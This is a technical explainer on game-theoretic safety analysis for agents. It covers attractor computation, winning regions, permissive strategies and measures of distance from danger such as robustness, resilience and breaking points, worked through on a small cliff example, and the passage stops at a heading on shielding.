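# Reachability and distance to unsafe states as measures of safety for agents in adversarial environments

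## Which states are safe when the environment works against the agent?

Reachability analysis is the study of which states a system can get into from its current state. Engineers use it to check whether a circuit, program or controller can enter any state they have listed as unsafe. An agent is anything that chooses one action after another, such as a robot, a driving program or a video game player. Whether it can enter an unsafe state also depends on its environment, which is everything that moves outside its control. A car alone in a car park can avoid a collision indefinitely, but if a pedestrian is there too, whether it can do so depends on how fast it can stop and what the pedestrian can do.

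An *unsafe state* is one that the agent must never enter under its specification, such as a collision. We can judge an agent's safety by whether it can reach an unsafe state, how likely it is to do so, or how far it is from the nearest one. Each measure requires an assumption about the environment, and the most cautious is that the environment does whatever is worst for the agent. This assumption is useful even when the environment is not hostile, as with pedestrians, because a guarantee that holds against the worst behaviour also holds against every other behaviour.

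Good average performance does not guarantee safety, because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) defines 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games, such as the duck avoiding the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway, and reports tests of six agents trained for a high average score with well-known deep learning methods. All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four properties held for every agent, and those were so easy that random play satisfied them more than half the time. Some agents satisfied properties that people find hard, such as not dying, but violated many that need no foresight, such as not walking out of bounds. Giacobbe and colleagues put the safety question in two forms that they treat as mirror images, asking whether the environment can steer the system into a bad state and whether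 the agent can guarantee that it stays in good ones.

The mathematics for answering this question is much older than these agents. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to construct a system from a logical specification so that it meets the specification for every input. In 1965 Robert McNaughton proposed treating the problem as a game between the system and its environment. Lawrence Landweber found an error in McNaughton's solution, and he and J. Richard Büchi published a correct one in 1969. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) covers the subject from logic and automata to algorithms.

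### The game graph

A *game graph* is a set of states and moves in which each state belongs to either the agent or the environment, and the owner of the current state picks the next move. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on safe and accountable autonomous systems, uses a version in which the agent and the environment alternate moves. The agent's moves are labeled with actions, and every state has at least one outgoing move, so the game can always continue. A *round* is one action by the agent followed by one move by the environment, and a *play* is the resulting infinite sequence of states.

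Most of what follows uses a small game as its example. The agent has four states, a1 to a4, and two actions, L and R. There is one unsafe state, X.

| Agent's state | Where the environment can move after L | Where the environment can move after R |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | a1 | a2 |
| a2 | a1 or a3 | a3 |
| a3 | a2 | a2 or a4 |
| a4 | X or a1 | X or a1 |

The agent is like a walker on a windy cliff. R is a step towards the edge and L is a step inland. The wind is the environment, which determines the rest of the outcome. Where the table has a single entry, the environment has no choice.

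The table leaves out the environment's eight states, one for each combination of an agent state and an action. For example, (a3, R) is the state in which the agent has just played R in a3 and the environment has yet to move. X has a single move, back to itself, so that play can continue after the disaster.

A *strategy* for the agent is a rule that gives, for each history of play, the set of actions the agent may take next. The *safety objective* is that play never enters an unsafe state. A strategy is *winning* from a given state if every play that starts there and follows the strategy meets this objective, whatever the environment does. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) also requires a winning strategy to always leave the agent at least one action, because otherwise a strategy that forbids every action would count as winning.

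These definitions sort the states into three kinds. The states in X are unsafe. A *doomed* state is outside X, but the environment can force the agent from it into X. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the agent can avoid X forever, whatever the environment does.

### Possible, forced and probable

Can play get from a1 to X? The answer depends on what "can" means.

On the weakest reading, X is reachable if some sequence of moves leads there. For example, the agent plays R three times, the environment answers the third R with a4, the agent plays any move, and the environment picks X. Ordinary graph search finds such a path by ignoring who owns which state. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) presents this as the right question for a closed system, one that does not interact with anything outside it. For an agent it is far too pessimistic,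 because a path to X exists from all four agent states, including a1, where the agent could stay forever by playing L.

Under a stronger definition, X is reachable only if the environment can force the system into X whatever the agent does. This is true from a4 but not from a1. De Alfaro and colleagues describe the corresponding computation as a search in an And-Or graph. One good move is enough at an Or vertex, but every move must be good at an And vertex because the other side chooses. Both this search and ordinary graph search take time proportional to the size of the graph. However, forced reachability is complete for polynomial time, while ordinary reachability is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space, so most computer scientists expect forced reachability to be harder to spread over many processors.

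The last reading replaces the environment with chance. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. Only the agent makes choices, so an MDP amounts to a one-player game.

Suppose a fair coin replaces the environment's choices in the example. From a4, the agent then moves to X with probability one half and otherwise to a1, where it can stay forever. The lowest possible risk of reaching X from a4 is therefore one half, whereas with a hostile environment reaching X was certain. From a1, a2 or a3, the agent can avoid all risk, but if it always plays R it will eventually reach X with probability 1, because each trip along the cliff brings another chance of reaching X. The probability of reaching X thus depends on both the state and the strategy, so quoting it for a state alone requires a convention, such as assuming that the agent plays as safely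 as it can.

### Working backwards from X

A state is lost if the environment can force the agent from it into X, the set of unsafe states. We can find the lost states by working backwards from X. A state where the environment moves is lost if any available move leads to a lost state, since the environment will take that move. A state where the agent moves is lost only if every available action leads to a lost state.

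In the example the computation goes like this:

- At the start, the set of lost states holds only X.
- Step 1 adds (a4, L) and (a4, R), because from either of them the environment can move to X.
- Step 2 adds a4, because both of its actions lead to states that step 1 added.
- Step 3 adds (a3, R), because from there the environment can move to a4.
- Step 4 adds nothing. The action R in a3 leads to a lost state, but L in a3 leads to (a3, L), from which the environment can only move to a2.

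The result is the *attractor* of X, which consists of the unsafe states and all states from which the environment can force the agent into an unsafe state. The only agent state in the attractor is a4. The states a1, a2 and a3 are in the winning region, where the only action the agent must avoid is R in a3.

Choosing R in a3 leads to a2 or a4, neither of which is itself unsafe, so a safety check that looked only one round ahead for X would allow R. The choice is still dangerous because it can lead to a state from which the environment can force X. The backward computation detects this danger no matter how many rounds away X is.

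In symbols, let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. For any set of states $Y$, let $\mathrm{Pre}(Y)$ contain every environment state with at least one move into $Y$ and every agent state whose moves all lead into $Y$. Then set

$$A_0 = U, \qquad A_{k+1} = U \cup \mathrm{Pre}(A_k).$$

Each set contains the one before it, so in a graph with $n$ states the sets stop growing after at most $n-1$ steps. The set at which they stop is the attractor. It is a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule again doesn't change it.

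The set of lost states is also the *least* fixed point of the rule, obtained by starting from $U$ and adding only the states the rule requires. The definition has to specify the least one because the set of all states is also a fixed point, since every move from every state leads to some state. Choosing that fixed point would make every state in the example lost, including a1. Equivalently, the winning region is the *largest* set of states that contains no unsafe state and within which the agent can keep the play.

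### Why one side always wins, and why it needs no memory

The backward computation finds which states are lost and also gives each side a strategy. These strategies prove that from every state, one side or the other can force a win.

From any state outside the attractor, the agent can stay outside it forever, whatever the environment does. If the state belongs to the environment, no move from it leads into the attractor, because one such move would have been enough to add the state to the attractor. If the state belongs to the agent, at least one action leads to another state outside, and the agent can choose such an action every time. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls such a set closed, meaning that one player has no move out of it and the other always has a move that stays inside.

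Every state in the attractor was added at a numbered step, with the unsafe states at step zero. From a state added after step zero, at least one move leads to a state added earlier if the environment controls the state, and every action does if the agent controls it. The environment can therefore force play into an unsafe state in finitely many moves by always choosing a move that lowers the step number.

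The two forms of the question that Giacobbe and colleagues posed therefore have complementary answers, because the environment can steer play into X from exactly those states where the agent cannot guarantee to stay out. This can fail when both sides move at the same moment and use deterministic strategies, since neither side may then have a strategy that beats every strategy of the other.

The agent's strategy in this argument is *memoryless*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and not on how play got there. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that randomised strategies are no more powerful than deterministic ones in games where the sides take turns, so the agent would gain nothing by choosing moves at random.

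Whether the agent needs memory to stay safe depends on the form of the safety rule. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2022) distinguishes rules that forbid particular moves on the graph from rules that forbid particular histories. It cites as folklore that a memoryless strategy is enough for the first kind, but such a strategy may not be enough for the second. In the paper's example, the letters *a* and *b* must never both occur in one play. The environment first chooses one of the letters, and play reaches the same state either way. The agent must then choose the same letter, so it has to remember what the environment chose.

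The standard repair is to make two copies of the graph, one for plays in which *a* has occurred and one for plays in which *b* has occurred, and to mark the forbidden moves in each copy. The state then includes the history, so the memoryless result applies again, though the graph is larger. Colcombet and colleagues also worked out how much memory is unavoidable. Each history has a set of continuations that the rule still permits. When each state has finitely many moves, the number of memory states that an agent may need is the size of the largest collection of these sets in which none contains another. After *a*, the permitted continuations are those without *b*, and after *b* they are those without *a*. Neither set contains the other, so the agent needs two memory states here.

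The description of an unsafe state must include everything the safety rule refers to. If a robot may enter a room only before the alarm has sounded, the state must record whether the alarm had sounded when the robot entered, as well as whether the robot is in the room.

### Linear time, and linear in what?

A naive backward computation rescans the whole graph at every step. Keeping a counter for each agent state avoids this. Each counter starts at the state's number of actions, and the list of states to process starts as X. The algorithm takes states off the list one at a time until it is empty, and checks every move that leads into each one. If a move comes from an environment state that is not yet in the attractor, that state joins the attractor and goes on the list. If the move comes from an agent state, the algorithm lowers that state's counter by one, and the state joins the attractor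 and goes on the list only when its counter reaches zero.

In the example, X comes off the list first. The moves into X come from (a4, L) and (a4, R), so both join the list. Removing (a4, L) lowers a4's counter from 2 to 1, and removing (a4, R) lowers it to 0, so a4 joins the list. The only move into a4 comes from (a3, R), so that joins when a4 is removed. Removing (a3, R) lowers a3's counter from 2 to 1 and leaves the list empty. The remaining 1 counts action L, which the agent can take at a3 to avoid X.

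The computation examines each move at most once, so it runs in $O(m)$ time on a graph with $m$ moves, as *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* states. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) gives a tighter count by showing that the computation examines only moves that end in the attractor, and that a state needs a counter only once one of its successors has joined the attractor. The example has 20 moves, excluding the loop at X. The computation examines six of these, and a1 and a2 never need a counter.

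A linear-time algorithm doesn't settle the problem, because its running time is linear in the size of the graph. People rarely write out the graph and instead describe a system by its variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, examine how this affects the choice of algorithm. They study planning problems in which actions have several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. They treat the choice of outcome as an opponent's move, which makes the problem the same game.

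In 2025, Jain and others published a method for testing learned policies, where a policy is a rule that names one action for each state. The method runs the policy, finds paths that end in failure, and searches each path for the *fault*, the point where the policy could still have stayed safe but took an action that may lead to a state where it no longer can. In the running example, the pair a3 and R is the only possible fault. To find faults, the method must repeatedly decide whether a state belongs to the winning region.

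Schmalz and Jain express the answer as a value $V(s)$, which is 1 if the environment can force a failure from $s$ and 0 if it cannot. Start with 1 at the failure states and 0 everywhere else, then keep applying

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{a}\ \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $a$ runs over the actions in $s$ and $s'$ over the possible outcomes of $a$. The maximum is the environment's choice and the minimum is the agent's. For a4 both actions have X as a possible outcome, so its value becomes 1. For a3, L gives 0 and R gives 1, so the value stays at 0. This is the attractor computation in numerical dress.

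They compare three ways to find which states are safe. Below, $n$ is the number of states, $m$ is the number of actions, counted separately for each state, and $b$ is the largest number of outcomes of any action. The best cases assume that a safe policy exists.

| Algorithm | Method | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | spreads unsafety backwards from the failure states | number of failure states | proportional to $bm$ |
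| TarjanSafe | searches forwards, depth first, for a safe policy | size of the smallest safe policy | at least of order $2^m$ |
| iPI | starts from some policy and repairs it where it fails | size of the smallest safe policy | at most of order $bmn$ |

Prop-U is again the linear-time algorithm, since $bm$ counts the transitions. TarjanSafe was the most effective method in the 2025 work, but it can confirm states as safe only after it has closed the whole loop they belong to. Until then, it may re-explore the same states along every route that leads to them. Schmalz and Jain construct a task with $d$ layers and only $2d+2$ states in which TarjanSafe has to go through $2^d$ paths.

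The new algorithm, iPI, is a form of policy iteration, a classical method for MDPs. In the cliff example, the basic version starts at a1 with the policy that always plays R. This policy leads through a2, a3 and a4 to X, and the algorithm marks a4 as lost on the way back. It then changes the action in a3 from R to L and keeps the rest of the policy. The repaired policy goes from a1 to a2 and then moves back and forth between a2 and a3, where it cannot reach X, so a1 is safe. Every failed attempt marks at least one new state as lost, and there are only $n$ states, so the worst case stays polynomial.

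Each experimental run had 12 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. The problems included versions of standard planning tasks, some control tasks such as an inverted pendulum, and a new task modelled on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly past obstacles forever. The largest problem had 80 integer variables with a bound of 70, or roughly $10^{147}$ combinations of values. Prop-U ran out of memory while listing the failure states. A method that compactly encoded whole sets of states got further but ran out of memory after a few backward steps. The variants of iPI decided almost all cases within a second.

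This speed is possible on such graphs because a proof of safety can be small. An agent in a1 can stay there by playing L forever, so proving that a1 is safe doesn't require examining any other state. Many of the benchmark problems contain such loops, and a forward search finds one quickly.

On the older benchmarks, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast. On Flappy Bird, iPI scaled exponentially better on safe states, but the two hardly differed on states that were already lost. Schmalz and Jain designed Flappy Bird to bring out TarjanSafe's weakness, so the gap there doesn't show how the two compare on typical problems. A stronger reason to use iPI is its worst-case bound, which comes with no noticeable slowdown on the problems where TarjanSafe does well. Schmalz and Jain also tried a variant of iPI that considers the learned policy's preferred action first. It was slower than taking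 the actions in the model's order, because every ordering found safe policies quickly and the sorting took extra time.

### The most freedom a safe agent can have

A policy that iPI finds is only one safe way to behave. It is often more useful to know *all* the actions that are compatible with safety, so that the agent can choose among them based on its other goals.

One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows every play the other allows and at least one more. A winning strategy is *maximally permissive* if it allows every play that any winning strategy allows. In a safety game such a strategy exists, and Cano Córdoba gives the formula for it: in each state of the winning region, the strategy allows exactly the actions that keep play in that region. In the example, it allows L or R in a1 and a2, but only L in a3. It allows L in a2 even though the environment then chooses between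 a1 and a3, because both states are winning.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* states that a maximally permissive winning strategy disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. The strategy can safely allow any action that stays in the winning region, because the agent will still have a safe action wherever the environment goes next. It must block any action that leaves the region, because the environment could then force an unsafe state.

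Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, give two practical reasons for wanting a permissive strategy, which leaves the controller a choice of actions. A temporary fault may prevent the controller from taking some actions, and a permissive strategy leaves it others. Engineers may also want to refine the controller later, and a strategy that is too strict may already have ruled out the behaviour they need.

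They also proved that any game with a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game, and that the strategy is to stay in the winning region. For an example of a game without one, suppose the agent on the cliff starts in a1 and must eventually reach a3, with no deadline. It wins by playing L once, ten times or a thousand times, and then R until it arrives. A largest winning strategy would have to allow every such plan, so it would always have to allow one more L. But then it would also allow L forever, which never reaches a3, so no largest winning strategy exists.

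A deadline of, say, twenty rounds removes the difficulty. "Never let the clock pass twenty without having visited a3" is a safety objective on a graph whose states include the clock, so it has a maximally permissive strategy, like every safety objective. Bernet and colleagues apply the same idea to a game with a more complicated objective by adding counters and forbidding them to overflow. The result is a safety game, though it may be exponentially larger than the original.

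The maximally permissive strategy allows neither action in a4, because both leave the outcome to the environment. An agent that reaches a losing state through an error in the model therefore gets no guidance on which action is best. The strategy also does not rank the winning states. It treats a1 and a3 the same, although a single action can lose the game from a3 and it takes at least three from a1.

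## How can distance from danger be measured?

A distance from danger should reflect that an agent in a3 has less room for error than an agent in a1, although both are safe. Physical distance, such as metres to the cliff edge (negative beyond it), doesn't account for what the agent and the environment can do next. On a game graph, we can count rounds instead. The count depends on whether we assume that the agent resists the environment as well as it can, moves towards danger itself, or resists but sometimes fails to carry out its chosen action.

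### Forced distance

The *forced distance* of a state is the number of rounds the environment needs to force play into X when the agent resists as well as it can. The attractor computation already gives this number. Each step of the computation covers one move, and a round has two moves, so an agent state that joins the attractor at step 2 is one round from X. In the cliff example, that state is a4. The states a1, a2 and a3 never join the attractor, so their forced distance is infinite.

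In symbols, let $f$ be 0 at the unsafe states and infinite everywhere else. Then apply

$$f(s) \leftarrow 1 + \max_{a}\ \min_{s'} f(s')$$

to all other agent states until nothing changes, where $a$ runs over the agent's actions in $s$ and $s'$ over the states to which the environment can then move. The maximum is there because the agent picks the action that delays X the longest, and the minimum because the environment picks the quickest way to X.

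Forced distance is useful to an agent that is already doomed, because it shows which action puts off the disaster longest, in case help arrives or the environment makes a mistake. The measure doesn't help in a4, because L and R both allow X in the next round. In a larger doomed region, one action might leave ten rounds before the disaster and another only two.

Forced distance is no use for an agent that is still safe, because it is infinite throughout the winning region and so can't rank a1 above a3.

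### The robustness value

We can rank the safe states if we stop assuming that the agent resists. The *robustness value* of a state is the fewest rounds in which play could leave the winning region if agent and environment both moved towards that outcome. Let $\rho$ be 0 outside the winning region and infinite inside it, and apply

$$\rho(s) \leftarrow 1 + \min_{a}\ \min_{s'} \rho(s')$$

inside the region until nothing changes. Apart from the starting values, the only difference from forced distance is that the agent's maximum has become a minimum.

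Because both sides are treated as working toward the same outcome, ordinary graph search is enough again, this time to find shortest paths. Breadth-first search starts outside the winning region and follows moves backwards, one round at a time. In the example, it starts from a4 and X. The agent can get from a3 to a4 in one round by playing R, so a3 has value 1. The only new agent state that can reach a3 in one round is a2, which has value 2, and the only new one that can reach a2 in one round is a1, which has value 3. Each state gets its value when the search first finds it, because no later path can be shorter.

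Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, proposed the robustness value for choosing a safe replacement for an unsafe action, and a controllability value for agents whose observations are delayed. They report that the computation needed for the robustness value is proportional to the number of states. This is less than most other computations in this field need, although the version used here also requires computing the winning region first.

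The 2023 paper defines the distance as the length of the shortest path to an *unsafe state*. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis formally defines it as the length of the shortest path out of the *winning region*, although the surrounding text still refers to the distance to an unsafe state. On the cliff, the 2023 definition gives 4, 3 and 2 for a1, a2 and a3, and the thesis definition gives 3, 2 and 1. Every path to X must leave the winning region, so the thesis value is never larger than the 2023 value.

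The two definitions rank the states identically on the cliff, but they can disagree on other graphs. Suppose state p is one round from a doomed region that takes ten more rounds to cross, while state q is two rounds from a doomed state right next to X. The 2023 definition measures distance to the unsafe state, which is 11 for p and 3 for q, so p looks much safer. The thesis measures distance to the edge of the winning region, which is 1 for p and 2 for q, so q looks safer. The thesis's definition is better against a hostile environment, because the ten rounds inside the doomed region only delay a collision that the agent can no longer prevent. Similarly, a car going too fast to stop before a wall will hit it, however far away the wall is. The 2023 definition is more useful when the environment is often harmless, since the agent may then escape the doomed region.

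Cano Córdoba counts only the agent's states along the path, which is the same as counting rounds. A path of $k$ rounds has $2k$ moves, half of them the environment's. This matters when comparing numbers from different papers, because a plain search on the game graph counts every move and returns values twice as large.

### Resilience

Although a1 has a robustness value of 3, the agent is only two mistakes away from losing. It makes the first by playing R in a1 and the second by playing R in a3. The step between them requires no mistake, because the environment can move the agent from a2 to a3 whichever action the agent plays.

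*Resilience* is the number of times that something must override the agent's chosen action before safety can be lost, assuming that the agent otherwise plays as well as possible and the environment makes the moves that are worst for the agent. In the cliff example, an override replaces the agent's action with the other one, as when the walker steps inland but slips towards the edge. One override is enough from a3, and also from a2, because the environment can first move the agent to a3 without an override. From a1, it takes two.

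| State | Forced distance | Robustness value | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | infinite | 3 | 2 |
| a2 | infinite | 2 | 1 |
| a3 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| a4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016) introduced this way of counting in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*. They add *disturbance edges* to the game graph, which start in the agent's states and may lead to any state. When the agent moves, play may follow a disturbance edge instead of the agent's chosen move. This can represent a motor that fails, a robot arm that doesn't grip, or any other case where an action doesn't have its intended result.

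Unusually, nobody controls the disturbances in this model. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) explains why the two obvious alternatives work badly. If the environment controlled the disturbances, then on the cliff it would override every L with R. No state would be safe, and an engineer would learn only that no safe controller exists. If disturbances were random, the engineer would need a realistic model of how often they happen, which is hard to get for rare events, and building that model into the game would make the game much larger. Counting disturbances requires neither assumption, so the engineer has to specify which disturbances can happen but not how often.

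The agent also doesn't need a sensor that reports disturbances. It knows which move it chose and sees where it ended up, so it can detect every disturbance that changed the outcome of its move.

Resilience can be written in the same style as the other two distances. Let $r$ be 0 outside the winning region and infinite inside it. If an override can impose any of the agent's actions, the rule inside the region is

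$$r(s) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\ \max_{a}\min_{s'} r(s'),\ \ 1 + \min_{a}\min_{s'} r(s')\ \Big\}.$$

The left-hand term covers a round without a disturbance, in which the agent picks its best action and the environment's move adds nothing. The right-hand term covers a round with a disturbance, in which the worst action happens and the disturbance adds 1.

Resilience also ranks the agent's winning strategies. In a1, both L and R are safe, but an *optimally resilient* strategy plays L, because R leads to a2 and reduces the number of overrides needed to make the agent lose from two to one. Zimmermann (2018), in a talk also titled *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, credits Dallal and colleagues with showing that an optimally resilient strategy in a safety game never needs memory, and that both the strategy and the resilience of every state can be computed in polynomial time.

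### Long paths that need only one mistake

The gap between robustness and resilience can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a corridor has 100 states, numbered by their distance from the dangerous end. In states 2 to 100, the environment can push the agent one state closer to that end, whatever the agent does. In state 1, the agent can either return to state 2 or drop into X. All 100 states are in the winning region, because the agent can always choose to return to state 2. State 100 has a robustness value of 100 but a resilience of only 1, because the environment can push the agent to state 1 without overriding its choices, and a single override there sends it into X.

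The agent could instead be on a staircase of 100 steps, where the environment has no influence and the agent moves down only if it chooses to. The top step again has a robustness value of 100, but its resilience is also 100. An engineer who looked only at the robustness value would treat the corridor and the staircase as equally safe.

Resilience is never greater than the robustness value if an override can impose any of the agent's actions. If a path of $k$ rounds leads out of the winning region, $k$ overrides are enough to force the agent along it, and one fewer is needed for each round that the environment can force on its own. The robustness value is therefore an optimistic estimate of how many faults the agent can tolerate. The estimate is good when danger comes mostly from the agent's own actions, but poor when the environment can move the agent around.

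The robustness value still has an advantage over resilience because it measures time. An agent in state 100 of the corridor has at least 100 rounds before anything can go wrong. That delay matters a lot if a human supervisor can step in within 50 rounds, but a resilience of 1 doesn't reflect it.

The resilience of the starting state also doesn't show whether an agent can regain resilience between faults. On the staircase, the top step has resilience 100 whether or not the agent can climb back up after a slip. If it can, the 100 overrides have to come almost in a row to kill it, and an agent that slips once a day is in no danger. If it can't, every slip brings it permanently closer to the bottom, and one slip a day kills it in just over three months. This difference matters a great deal for a system that has to run for years.

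The result also depends on which disturbance edges the engineer draws. If a gust can throw the walker straight from a1 to a4, the resilience of a1 falls from 2 to 1. Neider and colleagues leave guidelines for choosing these edges to future work. Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020) give one example in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, where they build finite models of continuous systems and use disturbance edges to represent occasional spikes in the disturbance.

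### Goals that have no single moment of failure

Neider and colleagues extended the theory from safety to many other goals. In their introductory example, Donald keeps asking his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug, and she can go herself or send one of her brothers. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. If she sends Bob, Donald may get angry, which is tolerable as long as it doesn't happen infinitely often. If she sends Charlie, he may drop the jug, which would be a disaster even if it happened only once.

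A state has a finite resilience $k$ if the agent can tolerate $k-1$ disturbances but not $k$. Sending Charlie has resilience 1, which means that Alice cannot tolerate even one disturbance. Sending Bob has resilience $\omega$, the first infinite number, which here means that she can tolerate any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many. Going herself has resilience $\omega+1$, which means that even infinitely many disturbances would not make her lose.

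In a safety game on a finite graph, the value $\omega$ never occurs. An agent loses a safety game at a definite moment, after only finitely many disturbances, so a strategy that survives every finite number of disturbances also survives infinitely many. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, 2019) proves that $\omega$ also never occurs on infinite graphs if each state has only finitely many moves. Without that condition, there may be a separate strategy for every finite number of disturbances but no single strategy that works for all of them.

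Other goals are harder because the agent may have to take risks. Neider and colleagues work mainly with *parity games*, in which each state has a number and the agent wins if the highest number it sees infinitely often is even. In one of their examples, the agent can wait forever in a state where no disturbance can hurt it, but it would lose because that state has an odd number. To win, it must eventually move to a state where a single disturbance would be fatal. The method of Dallal and colleagues relies on avoiding harmful disturbance edges, which a maximally permissive strategy makes possible in safety games, but here the agent can't avoid them and still win.

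The general algorithm gives each state a rank and alternates between two updates. A *disturbance update* looks for states with a disturbance edge into a state that already has a rank, and gives them that rank plus one. A *risk update* looks for states from which the environment can either force play into a ranked state or make the agent miss its goal if it stays away from them. Such states get the rank that the environment can force, with nothing added. On the cliff, the agent's states receive their ranks as follows:

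- At the start, a4 has rank 0, because the environment wins from there without any disturbance.
- The first disturbance update gives a3 rank 1, because an override can turn L into R.
- The first risk update gives a2 rank 1, because the environment can reach a3 from a2 whatever the agent plays.
- The second disturbance update gives a1 rank 2, because an override can send the agent to a2.

A rank never changes once the algorithm has set it. In a game with $n$ states, every finite rank is smaller than $n$, and the process stops after at most $2n$ updates. States without a rank have resilience $\omega$ or $\omega+1$. To tell these apart, the algorithm solves a *rigged game* in which the environment may cause any number of disturbances. The agent wins the rigged game from exactly the states with resilience $\omega+1$.

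Resilience is hardly more difficult to compute than the winner, because the algorithm solves a number of ordinary games proportional to the number of states. For parity games it takes quasipolynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial and matches the best known bound for parity games without disturbances. The optimally resilient strategies again need no memory. Neider and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Huang and others for safety games. That method lets the environment control the errors and fixes their number in advance, so an engineer looking for the best strategy has to repeat the computation for one number of errors after another.

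The algorithm requires that the first few moves of a play never decide the winner by themselves. A goal such as "visit this state at most five times" breaks this rule. If only disturbances lead to that state, the agent wins every undisturbed play, so no state starts with rank 0 and the algorithm never assigns any ranks, even though six disturbances are enough to make the agent lose. Adding a counter to the state fixes this, as with the alarm and the deadline earlier. The cliff game already meets the requirement, because play that enters X stays there, and the agent loses exactly when play ends up in X for good.

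Resilience is much harder to compute on infinite graphs. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann study graphs that arise from programs with recursion, where a state includes the whole stack of unfinished procedure calls. Resilience is then the number of exceptions a program can tolerate before it violates its specification. In one small example the resilience equals the height of the stack, so the finite values have no upper bound and the ranking algorithm might never stop. They can still compute the resilience of the starting state, but their method takes triply exponential time. If the stack is only a counter, the problem is complete for polynomial space.

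Two strategies can both be optimally resilient even though one is better. Neider and colleagues give an example in which the agent is outside its winning region and has two possible moves. A lucky disturbance could return it to the winning region after one move, but not after the other, yet both have resilience 0. The same thing happens among the safe states in the cliff example. In a2, both actions have resilience 1 because the environment can respond to either by moving the agent to a3. But R always leads to a3, while after L the environment may let the agent return to a1. Resilience is calculated for the environment's worst-case moves, so it is the same for both actions.

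### Breaking points when outcomes are random

In the models so far, the only uncertainty besides disturbances is what the environment will choose. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) adds chance, extending resilience to MDPs and to games that combine chance with an opponent. In its example, a drone has to fly past trees in gusty wind. The shortest route runs close to the trees and reaches the target if nothing goes wrong. A longer route leaves enough room for the drone to arrive even after a gust. Grover and colleagues argue that a purely probabilistic model can hide the short route's weakness in an average, while a fully adversarial model may rule out efficient routes unnecessarily.

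When outcomes depend on chance, safety usually means keeping the probability of an accident below some limit. The *breaking point* of a strategy is the smallest number of disturbances that pushes this probability past the limit. Grover and colleagues prefer this measure to the largest number of disturbances the strategy can withstand, because that number may not exist. For example, a strategy might withstand any average number of disturbances below 2.5 but not 2.5 itself.

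Suppose that a fair coin replaces the environment on the cliff, the agent starts in a3 and always plays L, and the specification requires it to stay out of X forever with a probability above 0.7. Without disturbances, the agent never reaches X. One override in a3 leads to a4 with probability one half, and from there to X with probability one half, so the risk is 0.25 and the strategy still meets the specification. But with probability one quarter, play goes from a3 to a2 and back to a3. A second override there raises the risk to 0.3125, above the limit of 0.3, so it takes two overrides to make the strategy violate the specification.

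An adversary can average fewer than two overrides. It always overrides the agent's first action in a3, and if play returns there, it overrides again with probability 4/5. The risk is then exactly 0.3, enough to violate the specification. The second override happens in a fifth of all plays, so the average number of overrides, called the *expected breaking point*, is 1.2. The *worst-case breaking point* is 2.

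In a similar example from Grover and colleagues, the agent should reach a goal with a probability above 0.4. The worst-case breaking point is again 2. The expected breaking point is 1.1, because the best adversary always disturbs the agent in the first state and then disturbs it in another state with probability 0.2. They recommend the expected count where disturbances are frequent and the worst-case count where people need a guarantee, since an average can hide rare plays in which very few disturbances make the agent fail.

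Chance also removes the upper limit on the number of disturbances needed. In a game without chance, a finite resilience is always smaller than the number of states. On the cliff with the coin, suppose we require only that the agent keep *some* chance of staying safe. An adversary then has to make X certain to break this requirement. From a3 the expected breaking point is 8, meaning that this takes eight overrides on average. The worst-case breaking point is infinite, because the coin can keep landing in the agent's favour and so no fixed number of overrides is enough in every play.

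For goals that require the agent to arrive somewhere, Grover and colleagues also measure the *frequency* of disturbances. Wind might keep the drone away from its target forever, but only by pushing it back again and again. The total number of disturbances is then infinite, so they ask what fraction of steps the wind must disturb. A strategy that fails only if one step in three is disturbed is much more robust than one that fails at one in a thousand. This measure adds nothing for safety goals. Either the required frequency is 0, because no more disturbances are needed after the first accident, or no amount of disturbance can break the strategy.

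The choice between the two counts affects how hard they are to compute:

| Count | Checking a given strategy | Finding the most resilient strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | polynomial time | as hard as a stochastic shortest-path game |
| Worst case | polynomial space | polynomial space |

In a stochastic shortest-path problem, the goal is to reach a target with the least total weight when moves have random results. Here the target is the accident, each disturbance has weight 1, and everything else has weight 0. When there is also an opponent, the known methods only approximate the exact answer. Problems solvable in polynomial space may take exponential time, but checking a strategy against a worst-case count of $k$ disturbances takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in $k$, so small counts remain manageable.

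The agent also needs a different kind of strategy for each count. For the expected count, it needs no memory but may have to choose its actions at random. For the worst-case count, it may need to track how many disturbances have already happened, because the best action with two still to come can differ from the best action with one. In the safety games of Dallal and colleagues, by contrast, one action per state is enough.

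All of these counts weight every disturbance equally, so a light gust and a failed motor each add 1. Grover and colleagues note that each kind of disturbance could have its own weight, and the measure would then be the sum of those weights. They keep the weights equal partly because setting realistic ones requires detailed knowledge of the system.

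## How does a shield keep a learning agent safe?

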